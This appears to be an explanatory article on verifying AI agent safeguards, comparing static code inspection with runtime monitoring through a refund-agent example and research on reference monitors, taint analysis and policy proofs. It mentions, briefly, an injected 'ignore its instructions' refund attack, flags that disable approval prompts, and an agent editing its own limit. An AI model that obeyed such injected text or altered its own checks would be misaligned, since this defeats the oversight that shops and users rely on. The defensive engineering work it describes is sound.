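# Static code inspection versus runtime monitoring for verifying AI agent safeguards

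## What it means for a safeguard to be enforced

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, and ordinary software carries them out. A badly chosen action can do harm, so developers add safeguards, such as approval steps, permission rules and filters, to prevent, limit or report harmful actions. Engineers have two broad ways to check whether a safeguard acts. Static code inspection means examining source code and configuration, by hand or with a tool, without running the system. Runtime monitoring means observing a system's actions while it runs and comparing them with a policy.

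A reviewer who finds a function in an agent's repository that asks a human to approve large refunds knows only that someone wrote it. Whether a large refund will actually wait for a human depends on several other facts, some of which lie outside the repository.

### How an agent acts

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything except the model: the loop that calls the model, the tools it can use, the text it receives and the safety controls. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that the word meant an evaluation suite in older machine-learning usage. The newer sense, current since early 2026, concerns running an agent rather than testing one.

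The model cannot act directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle for developers who build on its Claude models. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. The harness runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then makes another call or finishes. The model never receives the function's code, only the description and the results.

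Everything the agent does to the outside world passes through ordinary software, the harness, which an engineer can read. That code does not show which call the agent will make next or with what arguments. The developer also does not always have the whole harness. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, and the developer's application is usually notified of the call after it has finished.

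### Recording and blocking

Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* describes static inspection as reasoning from a program's code about all the behaviors possible at run time. Runtime monitoring examines what the program did or is about to do. It uses a trace, the recorded sequence of events from one run, such as an order lookup, a refund request and a refund payment. Runtime verification is a form of monitoring in which engineers write the policy in a formal language and derive the monitor from it.

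Runtime monitors differ in whether they can block an action or only report it. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) covers only detection. The monitor reports that a run has broken a rule, either while the system runs or later from a stored trace, and typically does not intervene. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a blocking monitor for coding agents. It intercepts each system call (a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file) and evaluates it before the operating system executes it, so a denied call never takes effect. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers both behaviors as settings of one policy engine for agents. LOG_ONLY evaluates each request and logs the decision, while ENFORCE also applies it.

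A monitor that only records still has uses. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, compares such a mechanism to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in, but the owner will see the damage. The tutorial adds that computer systems rarely rely on this approach, because a clever attacker can undo both the logical damage and the record of it. With refunds, a recording monitor can show the shop what was paid out, but only after the money has left its account.

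Blocking an action requires an enforcement point, the place in a running system where software checks the action and can stop it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the boundary chosen for enforcement determines which operations a check can detect and which effects it can prevent. For example, a check on tool calls detects the request to run a script, while a check on system calls detects each file the script opens.

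### Five claims about one approval check

A shop might run a customer-service agent that can look up orders, send messages and call a refund tool, which takes an order number and an amount. The tool's code requires human approval for any single refund above $100. The harness pauses the run, shows the request to an employee, and continues only if the employee agrees. This is an ordinary arrangement. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists authorizing large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight, and gives an example of an attack in which a customer message tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1000.

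Someone who reports that this safeguard exists could mean any of five things.

1. The check is in the code.
2. The deployed version contains the check, and the check is switched on.
3. Every refund above $100 passes the check before any money moves.
4. The check decides correctly.
5. The agent cannot alter the check.

Each can be false while everything above it on the list is true.

A safeguard can appear in the repository as a rule with no mechanism to enforce it. For example, a developer may have written "ask a human before refunding more than $100" only in the model's instructions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as a kind of operating system, explains why such an instruction cannot enforce the rule. The model receives the rule and the customer's message as parts of one text, so the message can override the rule, however carefully the rule is worded.

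The running system can also differ from the code in the repository. A reviewer may be reading this week's code while customers are using last month's build, or the build may be current but a setting disables the check. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a command-line flag that disables all of these prompts, though a reviewer would still find them in the source code.

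The AWS tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* shows a milder version of the problem. It builds a refund tool and sets a $1,000 limit in a policy file (policy-as-code). The rule doesn't exist in the cloud account until the developer adds the file to the project and deploys a second time. Forgetting that deployment does little damage in ENFORCE mode, because the engine denies anything no rule permits and the shop would soon notice that no refunds were going out. Leaving the engine in LOG_ONLY mode is worse, because it logs denials without enforcing them, so refunds of any size go through.

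A running check may still miss actions. In the refund agent, the condition is inside the refund tool. If a developer later adds a tool for granting store credit, or one that can send any web request to the payment provider, money can leave without meeting the condition. Some frameworks have documented gaps of this kind. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can attach a check that runs every time a tool is called. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these checks run on functions the developer defines, but not on the built-in shell, computer-control and file-patching tools or on tools that OpenAI hosts.

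Enforcement also depends on timing. By default, the same toolkit runs its checks on user input in parallel with the model to save time, and OpenAI warns that tools may already have run by the time a check detects a problem. The agent could issue a refund before the check on the message that prompted it has finished. To prevent this, the developer has to select the blocking mode.

An enforcement point's coverage is the share of a system's actions, or kinds of action, that it checks. Claims of full coverage should be checked by counting. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating-system layer that vets agents' tool calls. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system had a check. A later count inside the running system found 59 paths, 43 of them with a check, and the revised paper withdraws the claim. The safeguard was running throughout and covered every tool,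 but six paths among direct system calls had no check.

A check can also run on every refund and still give the wrong result. If a programmer stores a $100 limit in cents, as 10,000, but compares it with refund amounts in dollars, the check passes every refund up to $10,000. When a person makes the decision, the check may fail because they aren't paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that manual review can become habitual. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the approval rate alone does not show that people approve the wrong things.

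Sometimes an approval step runs without a person deciding anything. The sample program in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* marks a tool for cancelling orders as needing approval, and the run pauses when the model calls it. The program then approves every pending request in a loop. That is harmless in a teaching example, but a team that copied it would have an approval step in its repository that runs on every cancellation without a person approving any of them.

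Other safeguards, called model-based guardrails, use a second machine-learning model to make the decision. In *AgentBouncer*, a language model judges the necessity and safety of any request that the fixed rules do not cover. Reading the code around such a guardrail shows when it runs and what happens to its answer, but not how often the answer is right.

The written rule may itself fail to achieve its purpose. A rule that applies to "any single refund above $100" permits three refunds of $90 on the same order, and a check that passes all three has applied the rule correctly.

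All of this can stop being true if the agent can change the check. Suppose the $100 limit is in a settings file and the agent has a tool for editing files. One edit raises the limit to $10,000, and from then on the check still runs on every refund but stops almost none of them. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the general problem by asking whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access a given file. To answer, someone has to find out whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara may change who may change that list, and so on. For the refund agent, someone has to examine the refund tool, then the settings file, then whatever account controls the permissions on that file.

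A safeguard is enforced if the system consults it before every action it covers and the safeguard's decision takes effect. Engineers often use the term more loosely. An enforced safeguard can still make bad decisions, and it will not stay enforced for long if the agent can edit it. A reviewer who finds an approval function in the code has established only that it is there. Whether they can establish more depends on what else they read and whether the running system matches it.

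### The reference monitor

The requirements that a check cover everything and resist tampering come from a report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The report considered shared computers on which people with different security clearances ran their own programs. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write a program to subvert the operating system. Anderson's panel recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

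The mechanism that enforces a safeguard must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can change it can remove its protection. It must always be invoked, because any program that bypasses it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to certify that it works in all cases.

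Anderson applied the test to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, acting as a kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyze completely.

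The size requirement differs from the other two because it concerns whether anyone can know that they hold. It also means the original design already combined code inspection with runtime monitoring, since people examine the monitor's code before it acts on the running system.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement of constant invocation its lasting name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They extended it to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they distrusted systems that remember an earlier approval to save time. For an agent, complete mediation means that no covered action can take effect without passing an enforcement point. Remembered approvals call for the same caution in an agent. If the shop's employee ticks a box to stop further questions about one customer, and the shop then lowers its limit, the harness has to discard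 the stored answer.

Current work on agents builds directly on the 1972 design. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a reference monitor holds each tool call and computes the state the call would produce. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor blocks the call, discards the projected state and returns feedback to the agent. Otherwise the call runs and the new state becomes the current one. If the policy limited the total refunded on each order, a monitor that kept that running total in its state could stop the third refund of $90.

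A runtime monitor that enforces a safeguard has to sit outside the model, as *Ring-0 by Default* argues. Even there, it can fail if it doesn't cover every path. If the monitor is itself a model, it can also fail because it still receives text that the agent controls.

Researchers disagree about how best to establish that a real system has these properties. Saltzer and Schroeder made an early case for putting code inspection first, arguing that normal use almost never exercises an improper access path, so finding one takes line-by-line reading. Anderson added that a failed attempt to break into a system leaves its security unknown. Runtime verification researchers such as Leucker and Schallhart hold that when a system's behavior depends heavily on the autonomous parties in it, analysis before execution becomes next to impossible, and one should check the runs that actually occur. *Toward Safe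 LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lends this view some support. It rates runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on language-model agents, with guarantees that cover only single steps or short horizons. Others want both methods. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) found the two complementary for verifying the permission checks inside the Linux kernel. *Static and dynamic analysis* argues more broadly that the two fields grew up in separate communities and differ less than their practitioners suppose.

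## The case for inspecting the code

A shop's refund agent might pay out ten thousand ordinary refunds before anyone asks for one in a foreign currency. If the code for foreign refunds skips the approval step, a runtime monitor cannot detect the problem until such a request arrives. Someone reading the code can find the problem before the shop deploys the agent.

The case for code inspection rests mainly on faults in paths that no run has taken yet. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email agent whose developer adds a step for drafting replies to normal-priority mail but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The agent drafts a reply and silently stops. Runtime checks on individual actions would miss the fault until a normal-priority message arrived, and even then there would be no forbidden action to detect. An analysis of the workflow finds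 the fault without running the agent, because no step follows the drafting step.

Inspection also has practical advantages. It happens before deployment, so it does not slow the agent's actions, whereas a runtime check delays every call it examines. Anyone with a copy of the source can repeat the analysis and compare results, while operators usually keep their runtime records private. Two of the studies below each examined more than 5,000 public repositories without needing the owners' cooperation.

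The technique determines how much of this an inspection delivers. Some techniques rely on guesses from variable names, while others can prove that a check precedes every tool call.

### Matching patterns

The simplest tools parse a source file into a syntax tree, which records structure such as a function call and its arguments, and compare the tree with templates of known mistakes. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, works mainly this way. CodeQL, also widely used, stores the program as a database of facts and queries it, so one rule can combine facts from several places in a function.

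In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for both tools to find flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer with access to files, the command line and stored passwords. One CodeQL rule looks for code that builds a file path from a variable whose name suggests outside input, such as "userpath" or "requested". It then searches the surrounding function for a call to any of eight functions that might confine the path to a permitted folder, and reports a missing check if it finds none.

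A rule like this can detect that a safeguard is missing, but it doesn't test whether the check comes before the file access or examines the same path. One of the eight functions is startsWith, a common way of comparing text, and calling it on an unrelated string anywhere in the inspected function stops the rule from giving a warning.

To test their rules, called ClawAudit, the researchers collected 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, each with the vulnerable code and its fix. They wrote the rules from the 229 advisories published before April 2026 and tested them on the 217 published afterwards. On the later advisories, recall, the share of real flaws a tool finds, was 21.7% for Semgrep's standard rules and 13.8% for CodeQL's. Adding the new rules raised recall to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL.

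The standard rules did badly because they were written for ordinary web applications, and agents do different things, such as loading third-party skills and fetching URLs that a model supplies. The gain was especially large for missing safeguards. Of 18 advisories about missing authorization checks, from both periods, CodeQL's standard rules found none and the extended set found 15.

But these recall figures are generous. A tool got credit for a flaw if it raised any alert in any file that the fix later changed, and the benchmark had no correct code to test for false alarms (reports of flaws that aren't there). Such a test favors rules that raise many alerts. When the researchers ran the extended tools on the whole OpenClaw repository, Semgrep raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL 3,756. A reviewer checked 25 from each and found three correct in each sample, a precision of 12%. All six correct alerts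 came from narrow rules, including one for authorization functions that allow access by default.

Patterns also fail when the mistake looks like correct code. The extended tools found at most half of the 16 flaws in which a list of forbidden items lacked an entry, because nothing in the code shows what the list should contain. A refund limit of $1,000 that someone typed by mistake likewise looks the same as one the shop intended.

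### Following the data

Taint analysis traces where a variable's contents came from, since the variable's name is weak evidence of that. The analyst lists sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and sinks, where such data could do damage. The tool marks data from a source as tainted and carries the mark through each assignment and calculation. If marked data can reach a sink without passing through a sanitizer, an operation that makes it safe, the tool reports the path.

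A developer might give an agent a calculator by passing the model's arithmetic to Python's eval function, which runs any text it receives as code. The model may write that text just after reading a customer's message that contains instructions. In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) therefore treat model output, along with function parameters, as a source of untrusted data. Their tool builds a graph of how data moves through a function and searches it for routes from these sources to risky operations, or sinks, such as eval, shell commands and database queries.

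Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A finding starts at 0.90 inside a function that the developer has registered as an agent tool, and at 0.55 elsewhere. A sanitizer on the path multiplies the score by 0.20, which takes 0.90 down to 0.18, and Agent Audit suppresses anything below 0.30. This reduces false alarms but can also hide real vulnerabilities. For example, Agent Audit counts a type check as a sanitizer, but a malicious command can pass a check that a value is a string.

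On a benchmark of 22 code samples with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 11, both without a false alarm. Some of the difference comes from what the tools are designed to examine. Ten of the flaws are in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and Semgrep found none of them. Twelve are exposed passwords and keys, and Semgrep found one. Agent Audit's developers built the benchmark themselves, and it is small, so the tool's 95% recall probably won't hold for unfamiliar code.

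Agent Audit follows data only within a single function. If the refund tool passes the amount to a helper function that pays the customer, Agent Audit stops tracking it there. Following data through a whole program takes far more computing. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave each of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries four hours on the OpenClaw repository, and 21 did not finish, including the one for command injection. Examining every path is possible in principle, but on a program of 16,000 files it can take more computing than a team is willing to use.

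### Mapping what the model could do

An analyzer needs a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, to follow code from one function to the next. In most software, it can build much of this map from the call statements. Agent code often has no statement that calls a tool function directly. The developer puts the refund function in a list of tools, and the framework, the library the agent is built on, calls the function when the model's output names it. A general-purpose analyzer can miss that connection.

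*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing connections by modeling 143 constructs from five agent frameworks. In its running example, a research agent can search the web or hand the task to a second agent, which can send email only after approval. The graph has arrows from the research agent to the search tool and to the second agent, and a path from the second agent through the approval to the email tool. The code doesn't determine which of these steps the model will take, so the graph contains all of them.

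Including every path that might be possible is called over-approximation, and it allows a guarantee. If the graph contains every path that real runs can take, and none of its paths breaks a given rule, then no real run can break that rule. An analysis is sound for a rule if a clean result always means that no run breaks it.

A bad path in G, however, may be one that no run could take, in which case the tool's report is a false alarm. A sound tool can't avoid this by discarding doubtful paths, since one of them may be real. It also can't calculate R exactly, because no algorithm can do that for every program. It therefore has to include some paths that no run could take. A language model adds more of these, because the tool has to assume that the model could request any available action at any turn.

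AgentFlow is designed to report too many risks rather than too few, but in practice it still misses some. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 public agent programs to look for routes by which prompt text could influence a sensitive tool, and it reported such routes in 238. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the route was real but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed; for example, it could read a file but not change one. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported routes, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed, mostly where developers had written their own wrappers or attached tools dynamically.

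Some of the 238 programs may have safeguards. AgentFlow's graph records approval steps, but its risk query, as the paper defines it, counts a tool as reachable whether or not the route to it includes one. For the shop, it would be more useful to check whether any route to a refund skips the approval.

### Proving that approval comes first

Xavier and colleagues answer that question for agents built as workflow graphs, in which the developer defines the steps and the permitted moves between them. Their tool, also called Agentproof, extracts the graph from the framework's own objects and labels each step by type, such as a model call, a tool or a human approval.

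1. It takes a list of sensitive tools from the developer.
2. It deletes every human step from a copy of the graph.
3. It searches the copy from the starting point, following every arrow.

If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, it has found a path with no human step, and the developer can see where the gap is. If it reaches none, every path to those tools in the original graph must pass through a human step, because the check removed only human steps. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

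Suppose the shop puts an approval step between the model and the refund tool, and a developer later connects the model directly to a tool that grants store credit. If both tools are on the sensitive list, the search finds the direct path to store credit and reports it. If nobody adds store credit to the list, the agent passes even though it can grant store credit without approval. Passing is still evidence that the approval step covers every refund made through the listed refund tool, which no number of successful test runs could provide.

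However, the proof applies to the extracted graph, and the extraction involves guesswork. For LangGraph, one of the four frameworks it supports, Agentproof identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names. It would miss an approval step called "manager_review" and raise a false alarm. It could also count "humanize_reply" as an approval, even if that step only rewrites the agent's text in a friendlier tone. The proof would then succeed for an agent that never asks a person for approval. Xavier and colleagues plan to detect the framework's own markers for pausing a run instead, which would be more reliable.

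Agentproof can also check rules about the order of events. It turns each rule into a small state machine and explores every combination of graph step and machine state. In one workflow, this exposed a missing review after an email draft that ten randomly generated runs had not revealed. This is a single case with simulated runs, but code inspection should have the advantage in finding this kind of error.

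An exhaustive search doesn't help if the rule is wrong. One of the paper's sample rules, meant to ensure approval of software deployments, requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one. A workflow that deploys once without any approval would satisfy it. The rule language cannot refer to past events, so deleting human steps is the better way to require approval before deployment.

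The published results are weak evidence of how often real agents lack approval steps, because the researchers wrote all 18 workflows in their benchmark and deliberately put defects in some. Ten workflows had no human step at all, which is simpler to check than whether a human step covers every path. Some of those ten did such harmless work that they arguably didn't need one.

### Finding loops without a limit

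Some safeguards limit how long an agent can run. Without one, an agent that keeps retrying a failed step can run up large bills or repeat an action many times. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a detector for missing limits. The detector makes a graph of the agent's model calls, tool calls and framework connections, finds the cycles, and checks whether each one has a limit on turns, retries or time.

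The detector does not count the model stopping on its own as a limit. In one example, the code keeps calling the model as long as each response includes a web search request. The model will normally stop making these requests, but nothing in the code forces it to. A limit also has to cover the right cycle. If each attempt at a task can take at most ten turns, but an outer loop can start new attempts indefinitely, the agent can still run forever.

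In 6,549 public repositories, the analysis found 340 loops that might lack a limit. A language model, GPT-5.5, filtered these down to 74. The researchers confirmed that 68 of them, in 47 projects, had no limit, by reading the code rather than observing the loops run without end. They also checked locations flagged only by two rival methods and found seven more loops that the detector had missed.

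The language model filter makes an inspection harder for outsiders to repeat exactly. Hou and colleagues ran the process three times on the projects with candidates. The code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the filter left 74, 73 and 70 alerts, which included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults. Without the filter, every run would give the same results, but only one alert in five would be correct.

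### Reasoning about the policy

False alarms are hard to avoid partly because programs can be so complicated. A team can avoid much of the problem by writing its permission rules in a smaller language, separate from the agent's code, and analyzing the rules alone.

AWS has done this for cloud permissions. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, a tool that translates a permission policy into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then either finds a request that the policy allows but a stated requirement forbids, or proves that none exists. According to *one click formal methods*, a column by AWS researchers, AWS's automated reasoning tools for permissions and networks run millions of times a day.

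AWS later designed Cedar, the language its customers use to write policies for agents. A Cedar request specifies who wants to do what, to which resource, and in what context. The request succeeds if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* shows a Cedar rule that lets users with a refund role call a refund tool for amounts below 200. Suppose the shop copied this rule but wants its agent to pay no more than $100 without approval. A tester who tried $50, $100 and $250 would get the right answer each time and conclude that the rule was correct. An engineer could instead write the shop's requirement as a second policy and use the solver to look for any request that the first allows and the second does not, such as a $150 refund. Once the engineer corrected the limit,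 the solver would prove that no such request remained. As *AutoCedar* (2026) notes, testing compares policies only on a finite set of requests, while this analysis covers every request that the system's declared types allow.

The designers of Cedar chose its features so that this analysis would be exact. *Cedar* (2024) describes the translation into logic as sound, complete and decidable, which means the analysis misses no disallowed request, raises no false alarm and can always reach an answer. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains how the same method can prove that two sets of rules authorize exactly the same requests, so a team can tidy up its policies without changing what they permit. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes similar checks for agents. Before rules are enforced, these checks warn about any that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

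This is the most complete guarantee that inspection offers an agent's developer, but it covers only one request at a time, so it does not rule out the three $90 refunds on one order. To stop the third refund, the shop would have to include the running total in each request, and other code would have to calculate that total correctly.

### From the text to the deployed system

Critics object that all these methods examine only the text of the code, which may not match the running system. The shop may be running an older build, or may have switched the check off. Some frameworks let an agent add steps or other agents while it runs, so the graph in use may no longer be the one that passed the analysis. The model of the system can also be wrong from the start, as when the step that rewrites text is counted as a human. Dantas and colleagues list inaccurate formal models among the weak points in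 verifying agents' plans.

Defenders of inspection can reply that teams can narrow the gap, for example by making the analysis a compulsory step in the automated pipeline that builds and deploys the agent. A version that fails then never reaches customers. Xavier and colleagues assume this arrangement. In their threat model, an attacker can alter the workflow files but not the pipeline or the verifier. They have not tested whether an attacker could design a workflow that passes every check and still does harm.

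Another way is to analyze the same text that the system will enforce. Agentproof has to reconstruct a graph from a program and may get it wrong, but a Cedar policy needs no reconstruction because the engine that decides each request evaluates the policy itself. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the policy sits outside the agent's code, and a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against it. AWS argues that this scales only if reasoning about the policies is easier than reasoning about the agent's behavior. Because the gateway enforces the policy, a proof about the policy holds whatever the model does. If the policy permits no refund above $100, the gateway will refuse one whether the model made an error or followed a malicious customer's instructions.

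This reply is persuasive for requests that reach the gateway, and AWS limits its own claim to tool traffic routed through it. Code inspection can help with requests that bypass the gateway by searching the agent's program for any other route to the payment provider. It can't show whether the shop has attached the policy to the live gateway and set it to block refunds rather than log them, so an engineer has to check that on the running system.

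## The case for monitoring the running system

A single refused refund can establish several facts that source code can't. Suppose a customer asks the shop's live agent for a $150 refund. If the log shows that the request reached the gateway and the gateway refused it, and the payment account shows that no money left, then the shop must have deployed its policy, attached it to the gateway and set it to block.

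A runtime monitor checks only the requests the model actually makes, whereas a static analyzer has to account for every request the model might make. For each request, the monitor only has to determine whether the action, added to what has already happened, would break the rule. That can be easy even when the program has far too many possible behaviors to analyze.

### From a rule to a monitor

To set up runtime verification, an engineer first decides which events to monitor, such as tool calls and approvals. The harness sends the details of each event to the monitor, for example "refund, customer 17, $90, 10:04". These reports, in order, form the trace.

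The engineer then writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. ContrAgent, the agent monitor in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), uses four standard operators: "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". Some other monitors use operators about the past, such as "once", which holds if something happened at any earlier point. With these operators, an engineer can write "always, if the agent deletes a record, someone once approved it" as a formula that software can evaluate.

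Software turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as events arrive. An example policy in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state at the first read. The second state has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send breaks the rule. The monitor needs to store only the current state, however long the trace becomes.

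Rules about money also need arithmetic, so ContrAgent keeps running totals in counters beside the automaton. At each event, it compares the totals with their limits and passes only the true-or-false results to the automaton.

Suppose the shop keeps its approval step for single refunds above $100 and adds a daily limit: without approval, the agent may pay one customer at most $200 a day. The rule could look like this:

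always ( refund(c, a) → approved(c, a) or paid_today(c) + a ≤ 200 )

Here c is the customer, a is the amount, and paid_today(c) is the total the agent has already paid that customer today without approval. A customer now asks for three refunds of $90.

| Request | Check on single refunds above $100 | Day's total if paid | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $90 | passes | $90 | allow |
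| Second $90 | passes | $180 | allow |
| Third $90 | passes | $270 | block |

The check on single refunds doesn't track earlier refunds. The monitor provisionally adds the third refund to the total, gets $270, and blocks the call before any money moves. It then discards the attempt, so the total stays at $180 and a later refund of $20 would still pass. ContrAgent treats rejected calls the same way and sends the model a message that identifies the broken rule and, where it can, the action that would satisfy it. In this case, the message could tell the agent to ask an employee for approval.

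ContrAgent's counters last for one session, so a customer who opened three separate chats could collect all $270. To prevent this, the shop would have to store the total by customer and day, outside any one conversation. It would also have to process each customer's refunds one at a time, because two simultaneous requests could both read the total before either updated it.

At any point in a run, a monitor can reach one of three verdicts on a rule:

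- **Violated:** no continuation of the run could repair the breach. If a monitor that only records had let the third refund through, nothing later that day could have undone the violation.
- **Satisfied:** no continuation could break the rule. A rule that the agent must check the customer's identity at some point reaches this verdict as soon as the agent does so.
- **Undetermined:** the outcome depends on what happens next. The $200 rule is undetermined after two refunds, because a third may follow.

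Compliance with some rules can't be determined until the run ends. If every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation email, a missing email could still be sent while the run continues. ContrAgent treats such a duty as pending, reminds the agent of it when the session ends, and records a violation if the agent still doesn't act.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad event never happens. Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps.

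The proof depends on the limits of what the monitor can observe. It sees only one run, so the rule has to classify each run without reference to other possible runs. It can't see the future, so it has to halt a run that breaks the rule now, even if later steps might have corrected the violation. And it can only halt a run at a definite step, so each violation has to be apparent by that step.

This excludes some rules that a shop might want. One is that the agent's replies to a customer never depend on another customer's file. A single run can't show what the reply would have been if the file had been different. Another is that every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it. In Schneider's version, a seller must provide a service once the customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing.

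Monitors can't enforce every safety property either. "No approved refund takes longer than 24 hours" is a safety property, because the breach happens at a definite moment. A monitor can detect the breach but can't prevent it, because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about limits on how long a program can be denied a resource. No monitor can enforce a limit measured in seconds, but if the limit is measured in program steps, a monitor can halt the program before it exceeds the limit. Later theorists showed that monitors can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties if they can also insert or suppress actions.

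*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static analysis. In its model, a program reads an input tape containing everything that can't be known beforehand, such as user input and the results of random choices. A language model's outputs would belong on that tape. A static analysis is given only the program's text. It must always finish, accepting the program if every possible run obeys the policy and rejecting it otherwise.

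Under this definition, static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, those for which some procedure always reaches the right answer. For example, "the program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so an analyzer can try every input of that length. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for all programs whether "the program eventually stops", which is known as the halting problem.

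Many ordinary security rules turn out to be just as hard. Hamlen and colleagues use the rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Suppose an analyzer could always tell whether a program would do so. It could then solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Build a program Q that runs P entirely outside the boot sector and, if P stops, writes to the boot sector.
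3. Give Q to the analyzer. Q breaks the rule exactly when P stops, so the analyzer's answer about Q also answers the question about P.

No such analyzer can exist, because no algorithm can solve the halting problem in general. A monitor can still enforce the rule by checking the address of each disk write before it happens and halting the program if the address is in the protected range. It doesn't have to determine in advance whether the program would ever attempt such a write.

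A monitor can also enforce anything that static analysis can, because it could run the same analysis as soon as the program loads. In this sense, monitoring is strictly more powerful. This assumes that the monitor can read the program's text, but Hamlen and colleagues note that real monitors make little use of it. If the analyzer has the source code and the monitor has only a compiled version with some information removed, each may be able to enforce policies the other can't.

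The result also concerns exact enforcement. An analyzer that over-approximates can still protect the boot sector, at the price of rejecting some harmless programs.

Hamlen and colleagues warn that monitors are not always preferable. Static analysis adds no delay and warns early, while a monitor may detect a violation only on some runs, and so late that someone has to undo a half-finished job. The refund agent might already have emailed the customer to promise $90 when the monitor blocks the payment. But some policies are simpler to enforce with a monitor, which leaves less room for mistakes in the enforcement code. The daily limit is probably one of them, because the monitor has to do only one addition and one comparison, while an analyzer would have to consider every series of refunds the agent could make in a day.

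### False alarms in ordinary software

Experience with Java programs suggests that a monitor can raise many false alarms, even though it reports only events that happened. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, in *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016), monitored the tests of 200 open-source projects against 199 rules for using Java's standard library. Researchers had written 182 of the rules by hand from the library's documentation, and software had inferred the other 17 from recorded runs.

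One documented rule is that programmers must lock a list shared by several threads of a program before looping through it, because another thread might otherwise change the list partway. The monitor detected that TestNG, a widely used testing tool, broke this rule, and TestNG's developers accepted a fix.

The team inspected 652 violations of the handwritten rules and judged 83% of them to be false alarms. It judged 98% of a sample of 200 violations of the inferred rules to be false alarms. Only 11 of the 182 handwritten rules exposed a bug. Inspecting the violations and preparing fixes took about 1,200 hours. The team reported 95 bugs, and developers had fixed 74 of them by publication.

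Three years later, the group tried again with 18 larger and better-tested projects. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues dropped 21 rules that the original study had found to be broken and inspected all 742 violations of the remaining 161. The share of false alarms was 86%, so the original result was not limited to small projects.

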